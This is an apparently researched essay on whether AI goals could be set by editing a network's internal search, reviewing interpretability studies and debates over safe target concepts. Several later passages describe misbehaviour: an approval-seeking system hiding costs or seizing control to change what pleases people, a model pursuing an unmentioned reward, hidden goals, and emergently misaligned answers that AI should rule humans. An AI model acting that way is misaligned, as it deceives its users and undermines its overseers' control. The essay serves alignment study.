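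Someone in the thread agreed that most tasks favour specialised methods, but said that specialised systems would not pose the greatest danger. They argued that a system able to handle unfamiliar tasks must have methods that work for more than one goal. The commenter answered that general ability can be very uneven. People can pursue almost any goal, but are much better at gaining status than at building large cubes of iron. Developers who retargeted their systems might then lose out to others who hadn't. A defender of the proposal was less worried about competition and thought developers could probably retarget all the systems that mattered, which would then promote human values inefficiently but well enough.

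The objection is more serious when more of a system's speed comes from heuristics tied to one goal. Even in chess, some knowledge would survive a change of goal. A player who wants to keep pawns still needs to know which pieces are under attack, but doesn't need to know who is winning. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that much of what a system learns about the physical world would survive too. It gives much less reason to expect this of estimates of long-term success, which depend on what counts as success. A retargeted system would probably have to relearn those estimates, and developers would need a way to check its progress that didn't bring back the outer alignment problem.

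### Imperfect tools

Shah's other objection was that weak interpretability tools would help much less with retargeting than with debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. If one debater can show that its opponent's network activity involves making pathogens, that is a useful warning even if nobody understands the rest of the network. A partial finding like this has no obvious use in retargeting, because researchers need to find the search, its goal and the target concept, and their translation of the concept has to hold in situations they haven't tested. Wentworth agreed that this difference was one of the main points at issue.

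Developments since then have mostly strengthened the objection. In the test-awareness study that Nanda cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better than complex methods. Partial tools have proved useful, but retargeting requires tools that are closer to complete. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that the hoped-for "grand theorem" would supply the reliable translation, and would still be valuable if trained systems turned out to have no general-purpose search.

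Other commenters suggested a less demanding use of the same idea. If researchers could read a system's goal but not change it, they could stop the training run, adjust the training and try again until they read the goal they wanted. This doesn't require the search to work with a new goal, so it avoids the chess-engine objection. But each attempt gives the interpretability tool another chance to be wrong. Suppose one training run in 100 produces the right goal, and the tool always identifies it correctly but also misidentifies 5% of the wrong goals as the right one. Out of 100 runs, about six would appear to have the right goal, and about five of those would have the wrong one.

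## Do trained networks contain a search that can be redirected?

Some trained networks plan ahead. Researchers have found representations of future moves in networks that play games, and of future words in language models, and have changed what the networks do by editing those representations. But most of the edits replaced one route or one word with another. No one has yet convincingly demonstrated the whole proposal, in which a capable system receives a new goal through an internal edit and then plans well for it.

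### Four tests

Four tests help distinguish a search that researchers could retarget from behaviour that only looks planned. A network passes the look-ahead test if it represents later steps and uses them to choose the next one. The agent that follows a stored table of walking distances would fail this test, although it always reaches its destination. A network passes the comparison test if it represents alternative plans and chooses between them. It passes the goal-location test if one identifiable part sets the goal of the plans, as two coordinates do in A\*. It passes the redirection test if editing that part leads to a good plan for the new goal. An edited agent that heads for its new destination but gets stuck behind a wall would fail.

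Retargeting depends mostly on whether we can find where a network represents its goal and redirect the network by changing it. A method can accept new goals without comparing candidate solutions, as the standard method of solving equations does. Look-ahead and comparison are still worth testing for, because a network that does neither is probably following rules tuned to one goal. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes "forward-looking" from "branch-aware" computation.

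A probe can't show whether a network uses the information it contains, so many of the studies use activation patching. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see how much the output changes.

### A maze network with two goals

An early experiment came close to retargeting on a small scale. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze, such as the distance from the fork in the route to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would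 have been right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. Eleven of them were most active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with their activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in 11%.

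They then edited the map by hand. Setting one number out of 32,768 to +5.5 often sent the network towards the corresponding place in the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step of the direct route to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the typical probability per step was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11. These probabilities multiply over a route, so at 0.647 per step the network would follow a ten-step route without deviating only 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after detours.

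Squares far from the usual route to the top right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have tracked cheese in other ways that the researchers hadn't found. The experiment also didn't show that the network plans, because the network may have learned which turn usually leads towards a strong signal without representing the rest of the route.

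### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move after processing the board once. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

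In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate list of activity for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its decision about the knight, even though White won't use that square until the following turn. The researchers tested this by patching in activity from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move,

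ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the network gives to that move. In layer 10, patching the square of White's second move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet setting just one of them in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. These results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, though the network may handle easier ones by rules of thumb.

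*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though the signal for that move was weak. Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it was undecided between two good first moves. Disrupting the square where one line would continue often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it considers the later consequences of both. However, the network used different attention heads for different patterns of moves, including one that mattered most when checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out that it was matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

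A network can also find a good plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it had the right move at an intermediate layer but chose a different final move. Its look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them its estimate of its chances of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

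This supports Shah's expectation that a trained system's behaviour would depend on much more than its search. It is also a problem for retargeting that a better search would not fix. Researchers might write the right goal into the search and get a good plan, but habits elsewhere in the network could override that plan.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The most detailed studies of learned planning concern a type of network that plays Sokoban and passes its activity through the same three layers several times before each move. Developers trained it by trial and error and didn't give it a planning program.

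In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which way a box would leave each square. The probes were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When the network had a few extra steps to process the board before moving, its plan became longer and more accurate, and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The network had also learned to gain this extra time by walking in circles before a move that it couldn't undo.

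Editing the planned direction of a box made it move in the new direction 49% of the time on average. The success rate was 82.5% when a move in any direction other than the original one counted, which allows for cases where a particular push would have ruined the puzzle. The researchers also edited the network's representation of which target it would fill next, which is closer to editing a goal. This worked only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% by the more generous count. They found no sign that the network assigned values to rival plans, but had low confidence in that result.

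Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers edited its activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the player or the box towards the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the player's route succeeded 90% to 99% of the time and edits to the box's route 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded no more than 34% of the time on average.

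The network had to work out the remaining moves itself after the edit, and in this sense it replanned competently. But its goal was the same throughout, and the researchers had to repeat part of the edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped forcing a worse one on it. This tendency is useful in an agent with the right goal, but an agent with the wrong goal would undo the researchers' work unless they had edited the goal itself.

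The following year, some of the same researchers explained how the network plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store routes. Activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from there. The network builds routes from both the boxes and the targets. On an open board, a 12-square route that grows by one square from each end per round therefore takes six rounds instead of twelve.

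A wall produces negative activity, which spreads along the route and erases it back to the last turning, so that another route can grow. If two routes from a box are possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network compares routes, which the earlier study had not found. The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and these developed the same kinds of channels and connections.

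The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had learned on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded out on much larger ones. Strengthening the connections that extend routes let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

The network's goal is much harder to locate. Each step during training carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so the network should prefer short routes, and it normally does. To see why, the researchers set up a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13, and filled in all but the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer one. It usually picks short routes because they connect first, not because it has a stored measure of length that makes it prefer them.

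The main goal of getting boxes onto targets also seems to be built in. The network reads the targets' positions from the screen, and its connections start routes there. Researchers might be able to move a target by editing the channels that track it, as they moved the cheese. But there is no obvious place to write a different kind of goal, such as "line the boxes up against the wall", which would require new connections. So even a network with a real, well-understood search may lack the separate goal that retargeting requires.

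### Words chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a language model plans ahead, because a line that ends in a rhyme has to lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that the model wrote each line word by word and thought about the rhyme only at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 also planned its rhyme in the later experiment that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse".

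*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the alternative to planning improvisation, in which a model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the last word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a similar standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes that word to appear and shapes the words before it.

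They tested this on five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest usually chose the right article. The largest model had features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and suppressing them made the model choose the wrong article more often.

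The same models planned very little in couplets. They mostly began the second line without having selected a final word, then, near its end, retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the largest model towards a different rhyme, it produced one about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for its normal rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models also used different mechanisms to choose an article and to rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have a piecemeal collection of planning abilities, which is roughly what critics of the general-purpose search assumption would expect. Planning improved with size, however, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than these.

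In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming in three families of open models. In the larger models, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line. But patching in activity from a couplet with another rhyme redirected only Gemma-3-27B, which switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. Patching had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept referring back to the first line's last word. Llama is much larger than Gemma, so size isn't the only factor. Judged by probes alone, all three models would have appeared to plan ahead.

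Longer searches may be difficult for a transformer to learn. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The networks learned to do this when the training examples were carefully chosen. For every point, they computed the set of points reachable from it, and each layer extended all the sets at once. But the task was harder to learn on larger graphs, and neither adding parameters nor letting the networks write out intermediate steps solved the problem. These were small networks trained on a single task, so the result doesn't set a limit on what large reasoning models can do.

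The table applies the four tests to ten of the studies described above. In the language model studies, the "goal" is only a rhyme or a word.

| Study | Look-ahead | Comparison | Goal location | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues (maze) | Not shown | Not shown | Partly: 11 channels, and others not found | Partly |
| Jenner and colleagues (chess) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
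| Cruz (chess) | Yes | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sandmann and colleagues (chess) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Changed a preference for safe play, not the goal |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 (Sokoban) | Yes | Not found | Not found | Routes often, next target rarely |
| Bush and colleagues (Sokoban) | Yes | Probably | Not tested | Routes only |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 (Sokoban) | Yes | Yes | Mostly built into the connections | Moves only |
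| Lindsey and colleagues (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes | Two candidate words | Yes, for a rhyme | Yes, for one line |
| Hanna and Ameisen (Qwen-3) | Yes, mostly over short distances | Not tested | Different for each task | Partly |
| Ma and Rui (three families) | In one model of the three largest | Not tested | Yes, for a rhyme in Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme only |

### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, do much of their searching in text. A model asked to plan a delivery round might write down two orders for the stops, notice that one reaches a shop after closing time, and choose the other. Anyone can read the later steps and the comparison between the two orders. The goal is in the prompt, and if the user asks for the least fuel instead of the shortest time, the model writes a suitable new plan. A reasoning model and its prompt therefore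 pass all four tests without anyone finding a search inside the network.

Wentworth was right to expect that training would produce systems able to plan for a wide range of goals. But in these systems, the search happens partly outside the network, since each new step depends on what the model has already written. Setting the goal has also turned out to be much easier by prompting than by editing activations. Similarly, moving the real cheese worked better than editing the maze network's representation of it.

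A model doesn't always make its choice in its written reasoning. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that models often write justifications for a wrong answer that researchers have nudged them towards. To do this, a model must already have the answer when it begins to reason, so some of the relevant processing is hidden. Hidden planning may also become more common. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training encourages internal planning more when a model has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier words, as in reinforcement learning.

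### What would an internal edit add to a prompt?

An edit might specify a goal more precisely than a prompt, because it could use the model's own concept directly instead of words the model has to interpret. But if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the words will usually activate the right concept anyway. The edit would then help mainly with goals that people find hard to describe, and for those goals researchers would also have trouble recognising the right concept.

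An edit to a network's internal goal might also be harder to override than a written instruction. An agent that works for hours reads web pages, messages and its own notes, any of which could contain instructions that conflict with the original ones. Researchers could in principle hold an internal goal fixed whatever the agent read. The Sokoban experiments suggest that they would have to keep applying the edit, or change the network's weights, to stop the network from returning to its old plan.

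An internal edit would matter most if the model had a goal of its own, separate from the prompt. It might follow instructions only because doing so usually leads to something else that training rewarded. Changing the prompt would then change its immediate task but not its underlying goal. In Wentworth's terms, the prompt would set a subgoal, and the outermost call to the search would be somewhere else.

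Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to get a reward described in its instructions, though it never mentioned the reward. It was choosing between two goals from its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that it had a goal of its own.

Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban network pursues a goal through internal search, but they consider it an open question whether any modern AI agent has such a goal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest looking for hidden goals by starting from a broad type of action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. They note that researchers have done little of this so far.

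A convincing test would put the stated goal in conflict with the suspected one across many tasks. Researchers would look for activity that predicts which goal the agent pursues, edit it, and check whether the agent then plans well for the other goal in tasks they had not used to find the activity. If the edit worked only in the original tasks, they would probably have found a habit specific to those tasks rather than a general goal.

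The maze network comes closest to an example, and it shows why the test would be difficult. Its two goals conflicted whenever the cheese was away from the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found channels for the cheese, which was visible in the maze and was the intended goal. They did not find a corresponding place for the corner, the unintended goal the network learned in training.

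## Could a safe goal be found among a network's concepts?

Even if researchers could replace a network's goal, they would need a safe concept to use as the new goal. The network must have such a concept, researchers must be able to identify it, and it must still be a good goal when a strong planner optimises for it. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a concept can be accurate enough to predict people's behaviour but too inaccurate to serve as a goal.

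Suppose researchers want an AI system's goal to be "what the user intends", and a bakery owner asks the system to cut her costs by a fifth. She also intends to keep selling good bread and paying her staff on time, though she mentions neither. Today's language models usually infer such things, so they have some concept of a user's intention. It is much less clear whether researchers could tell this concept apart from similar ones, or what a far more capable system would do if it pursued the concept for years.

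### Are human values a natural abstraction?

*Alignment By Default* considers a more ambitious target, human values as a whole. Wentworth argues that these could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is also a mess of evolved parts, but "tree" is a good summary because we can learn a lot about distant trees from one tree. "Human" is a good summary for the same reason, and Wentworth expects values to be one component of it, as branching pattern is one component of "tree". In 2020 he gave a 70% chance that a wide range of systems trained only to predict would represent human values in some simple way.

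He was much less confident that ordinary training would make a system pursue those values. He put the chance at 10% to 20% if the simple representation existed, and the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%. But he thought success would be unusually valuable, because the system would pursue actual human values rather than an approximation. AI systems will probably help design their successors, and small errors in their goals could grow with each generation. However, nobody could be sure the training had worked.

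Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, objected that "human values" could mean two things. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. Byrnes doubted that this was a natural abstraction, since he could see ten examples of it without recognising them. The second is whatever people have in mind when they use the phrase. A network can learn that from text even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. But people use the phrase inconsistently and often to display their own virtue, and Byrnes would not want to live with a system that maximised what they mean by it.

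Wentworth largely agreed. He is confident only that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. If the baker cares about the quality of her bread (b), her profit (p) and her staff's welfare (s), we can write her values as a function U(b, p, s). The hypothesis gives some reason to expect a network to have concepts for b, p and s, but much less reason to expect one for U, which determines how much profit she would give up to keep an apprentice.

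"Good bread" is a latent in the baker's model of the world, but she wants the bread itself to be good, not just to believe that it is. A goal therefore has to connect her latent to something outside her head. *The Plan − 2023 Version* calls this difficulty the pointers problem. The theory of natural latents could help because it gives conditions under which two minds' latents contain the same information about the same things.

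### Less ambitious targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The baker's instruction mentions only costs, but her intention also includes the bread. Her revealed preferences, the ones her choices show, may include working until midnight, though this is probably not in her interests.

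Rohin Shah was more optimistic about targets such as "be helpful to the user" than about human values. He thought helpfulness was also a natural abstraction, and that a system pursuing it was more likely to remain beneficial as the world and people's values changed. Wentworth similarly moved towards corrigibility. By the end of 2022 he thought the choice of target was an empirical question that depended on which candidates a network's internal language could express naturally.

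One of Wentworth's readers argued for "do what I mean" as the target. An instruction is a compressed description of a problem, and the system has to expand it as the speaker would. Any capable system must constantly translate brief, high-level descriptions into detailed ones, so it probably has the necessary concepts. Wentworth mostly accepted this argument but was unsure how safe the target would be.

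Another approach is to make mistakes about the target less harmful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motivations are those that make a system reject rogue behaviour. If the baker's system reliably refuses to falsify her accounts or to resist being switched off, a slightly wrong idea of her intentions might lose her some money but would not be a catastrophe. The system's concept of intention therefore doesn't have to be perfect, although it still needs a sound concept of rogue behaviour.

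Readers of *The Plan − 2025 Update* debated whether any edit could install human values. One thought the idea made no sense, because a mind's values are spread across its habits, principles and relationships. This reader argued that after a century of research, scientists might be able to make a person work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but the person's other values would take over again in the following decades. Another reader replied that people can easily plan for a goal they don't have, and that these plans are nearly as good as their usual ones, so an edit that kept someone planning for a different goal might redirect much of their ability.

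The first reader became somewhat more hopeful about long-term edits for well-defined research problems, if a tenfold loss of efficiency was acceptable. One such problem is how to make digital copies of human minds, which could then help control more dangerous AI. Human values remained a harder target because the edit would have to keep working however the system developed. But the narrower plan requires developers to keep a system capable enough to solve the problem but not yet too dangerous, and a rapidly improving system might pass through that range in days.

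### Would an advanced system's concepts be alien?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that AI systems don't build their thoughts from human concepts, and that the contents of even GPT-3 were probably very alien. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth argues that if human concepts had no faithful translation into a system's own terms, developers could not give it human values or make it follow instructions reliably. A system that cared about keeping "humans" around would have its own idea of what humans were, and might replace people with something that used fewer resources. Aiming for corrigibility would fail too, unless it was so natural a concept that even an alien mind would have it. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of disaster would be reasonable in such a world, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky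 is basically right about this.

Wentworth gives the example of a system that models the whole world at the level of quantum fields, much as the atom-by-atom simulator modelled the gear. If the system were given an exam question, it could simply predict which marks on the page would lead the examiner to award full credit.

One reader objected that a system with completely foreign concepts couldn't understand our science books. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which would take a long time however fast it could think. If it could understand our books, it could probably understand our values too. This is a good argument against completely foreign concepts, but a system might still understand intentions badly even if it understood electrons perfectly.

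In his reply to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expected an AI system to share human concepts for predicting the natural world, but fewer of those for choosing actions and fewest of those he calls reflective. A concept is reflective if its boundary depends on the mind that uses it. "Easy to understand" is reflective, because a system that never experiences effort may have no equivalent, while "apple" and "gluon" are not. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Language models match people more closely on everyday objects than on abstract words, which fits this pattern, although those models learned from human text.

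A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* made a similar exception for love, humour and probably consciousness, which may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. The usual answer is that a system can need a concept to predict people even if it doesn't need it to think about itself. People act on love and laugh at jokes, so a good model of people should represent love and humour. Even ideals that people never live up to can help with prediction, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

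Wentworth also gives this answer. He expects an AI system to use such concepts very differently from a person, but thinks they could still serve as targets as long as nobody assumes the system will automatically care about them. He is less sure than Yudkowsky that corrigibility is reflective. He thinks corrigibility overlaps heavily with the ordinary idea of an instrumental goal, which is a goal someone pursues in order to achieve another goal. For example, someone fetching flour for a baker stops when the baker no longer needs it.

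New situations are a bigger problem for the prediction argument. Byrnes points out that many words have approval or disapproval built into them. Nobody would say that a delicious pinch of salt had contaminated their chips, because "contaminated" means that something bad has happened. "Flourishing" likewise depends on what the speaker feels positively about. Wentworth replied that a system can represent "whatever the speaker values" without knowing the details. Byrnes accepted this, but a system that maximises flourishing needs the details, including how people would feel about things no human has yet experienced. Existing human behaviour may not contain enough information to determine those feelings.

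One proposed solution is to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The difficulty then lies in the extrapolation, which itself depends on how human minds work. The idea is also complicated and philosophical, so a network seems less likely to learn it without being taught than to learn "tree" or "intention".

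### The concept next door

If the network does have a concept of what the baker intends, it probably also has a separate concept of what she will approve of, just as it can distinguish a finished task from one that a rater will think is finished. For example, the system might make her costs look lower by moving a large bill into next year. She did not intend this, but she would approve of it, so training on her ratings would reward it.

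*Alignment By Default* suggests that poor data might help. If the ratings are noisy enough, a network that already has a simple representation of what people want may use it to explain the ratings, and never learn exactly how the raters go wrong. The data would have to be good enough to identify the right concept but too poor to reveal the process behind the ratings. Wentworth warned that there might be no such level of quality.

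We can estimate its size in a simple case. Suppose the ratings follow approval, except that a share e of them are random mistakes. Whenever intention and approval disagree, a rating provides an average of

D = (1 − 2e) · log₂[(1 − e) / e]

bits of evidence for approval. If e is 10%, D is 2.5 bits. Suppose also that the two concepts disagree in one case out of 100, and that intention has a head start of 10 bits because the network represents it more simply. After about 400 ratings, the evidence for approval cancels that head start. The ratings also have to rule out unrelated goals. For a goal that disagrees with the ratings in half of all cases, 20 bits of evidence take about 16 ratings. The window therefore runs from roughly 16 ratings to 400.

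If 40% of the ratings are mistakes, the window runs from about 340 to 8,500. More mistakes move the window but don't change the ratio between its ends, which depends on how often the concepts disagree. With a million ratings and 10% mistakes, intention would keep its advantage only if the concepts disagreed in fewer than about four cases in a million. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because training a network is not ideal statistical inference. They also assume that intention has a head start, but a network may represent approval just as simply.

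Reading the concept directly from the network would avoid the dependence on ratings but bring back the labelling problem. In Byrnes's example, researchers looking for "human flourishing" might find the activity that appears when somebody in a video says those words, but that activity could represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself. Targets such as "I am being helpful" are even harder to find, because researchers would have to identify times when the system was sincerely helpful, and it could behave the same way if it were only pretending.

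A system that pursued approval would be dangerous even if it was good at predicting people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of asking such a system for a plan to align superintelligent AI. If its goal is to please people in the short term, it will produce a convincing plan, but the plan may be wrong, since experts' disagreements show that wrong plans can convince people. If its goal is to please them in the long term, it has a reason to take control and change what pleases them.

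Approval also becomes harder to define when the overseer isn't there to give it. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader imagined a system that predicts an overseer's reactions perfectly. While she is present, her reactions keep its concept of acceptance accurate. If it then makes thousands of decisions she never sees, "would she accept this?" can refer only to its model of her, which might differ from the real person in ways nobody has tested.

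Another reader thought that somebody could always be present, and training would thoroughly test the system's ability to work out a person's opinions from its model of them. These answers are reasonable for a system that makes a few large decisions, but less convincing for decisions that are too numerous or complicated for people to check, which are the ones people most want to hand over.

### Unclear edges and a strong planner

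The baker may have no intention at all about some plans, such as replacing her apprentice with a machine or moving the bakery to a cheaper town, because she has never considered them. A network's concept of her intentions only needs to be as precise as its training tasks require, so two networks could agree about ordinary requests and disagree about these plans.

One of Wentworth's readers compared this with the question of whether a palm tree is a tree. Natural abstractions might exist but be useless for alignment if safety depends on such borderline cases. Wentworth replied that concepts are clusters of similar things, and that definitions with sharp boundaries represent them badly. The reader still objected that a cluster's position and size vary somewhat with the training data, and that most of the danger is at its edges.

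Errors at the edges of a concept matter more when a planner considers more plans. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 exploits a gap in the system's concept of intention and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A system that compares ten plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one. A system that compares a million will find about ten and choose from among them. Both systems have the same concept, but it is a tolerable goal only for the weaker one. An error that is small everywhere would do limited harm, as Wentworth's argument about approximate measures shows, but rare large errors are much more dangerous.

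A possible remedy is to set the target repeatedly during training, so that training pushes the network to make the concept more precise as its abilities grow. But researchers would then need their own precise specification of the target to train on, which gives up part of the advantage of using a concept the network has already learned.

### When the system's picture of the world changes

A concept can also stop matching what people wanted when a system learns more. A reader of *The Plan − 2023 Version* imagines people who train an AI system to respect their ancestors, which to them means keeping accurate histories, teaching children about the ancestors' deeds, and praying to the ancestors before big decisions. The system does come to care about the ancestors, but when it learns that there are no spirits, it keeps the histories and drops the prayers. But the people may have wanted to keep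 their rituals whether or not any spirits were listening.

"What the user intends" could similarly split into several concepts. At first the system treats the baker as having one set of intentions. With a better model of her mind, it finds that in the morning she wants a bigger business, that in the evening she wants more time with her children, and that no single quantity in her brain corresponds to "her intention". As with the smoker who says she wants to quit, the system would have several useful versions of the concept to choose from, and they may lead to different plans for the bakery.

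Wentworth expects natural abstractions to survive such changes because they summarise facts that stay the same under a more detailed description. For example, people could keep using the concept of temperature after they learned about molecules, though the concept of a soul has survived less well. If someone from the eighteenth century was deciding whether to eat meat and asked whether animals have souls, we would have to guess their underlying concern to give a helpful answer. So the third condition depends partly on whether "intention" is more like "temperature" or "soul". The mathematics of natural latents can't yet settle this, because nobody has applied it to a concept of this kind.

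### Is finding the concept the main difficulty?

Byrnes thinks that an AI system that learned from a lot of human language would certainly have a concept of human flourishing. In the brain-like system he expects, one part produces thoughts and another assigns values to them. Developers could find the concept and edit the second part so that it assigns the concept a very high value. He compares the result to a person who hears somebody they idolise praise the moon, and becomes devoted to everything connected with it.

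He does not know whether the result would be good. The system might prevent people from changing in ways that made them match its concept less well, or it might come to value the useful habits it had acquired more than flourishing itself. He does not think the plan is hopeless, but he also does not think anybody has strong reason to trust it. His main concern is how a system acquires its motivations. According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he expects such systems to have explicit reward functions, whose design will be critical for alignment.

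Yudkowsky ended his reply to Wentworth by doubting that machine learning could reliably make a system pursue the right concept, even if the system had a fairly short translation of it. He guessed that this was the larger part of their disagreement. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and gave retargeting the search as an example of what he hoped for instead. All three agree that having the right concept is not enough, and experiments on language models give some idea of how much more is needed.

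### Directions for character traits

Language models have internal representations of some good and bad traits, and researchers can use these representations to change behaviour. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts in two small open models. They asked a model the same questions while instructing it either to show a trait or to avoid it. They then took the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases as the direction for that trait.

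Adding the direction to the model's activity made the trait appear, and subtracting it weakened the trait. When further training gave a model one of these traits, its activity had usually moved along the corresponding direction. The researchers could also limit such changes by adding the direction during training, because this already supplied some of the shift that training would otherwise have produced.

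This is good evidence that the models have concepts of these traits and that the concepts affect what they do, but weaker evidence that researchers have identified exactly the right concepts. An AI judge scored the answers, so the direction for sycophancy could partly represent what that judge labels sycophantic. The baker's system could score well on such a test and still move her bill into next year. The experiments also used short conversations, in which the models had no opportunity to search for plans that exploit a difference between the concept researchers identified and the one they intended.

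### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Bad conduct seems to be a fairly general concept in these models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Some answers said that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The code was the same, so the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

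The natural abstraction hypothesis offers one explanation. If a model already groups many kinds of harmful behaviour under one concept, training can change its behaviour more easily through that concept than by teaching it a special rule about code. This suggests that training can act on a broad moral concept, although here the effect was accidental and harmful.

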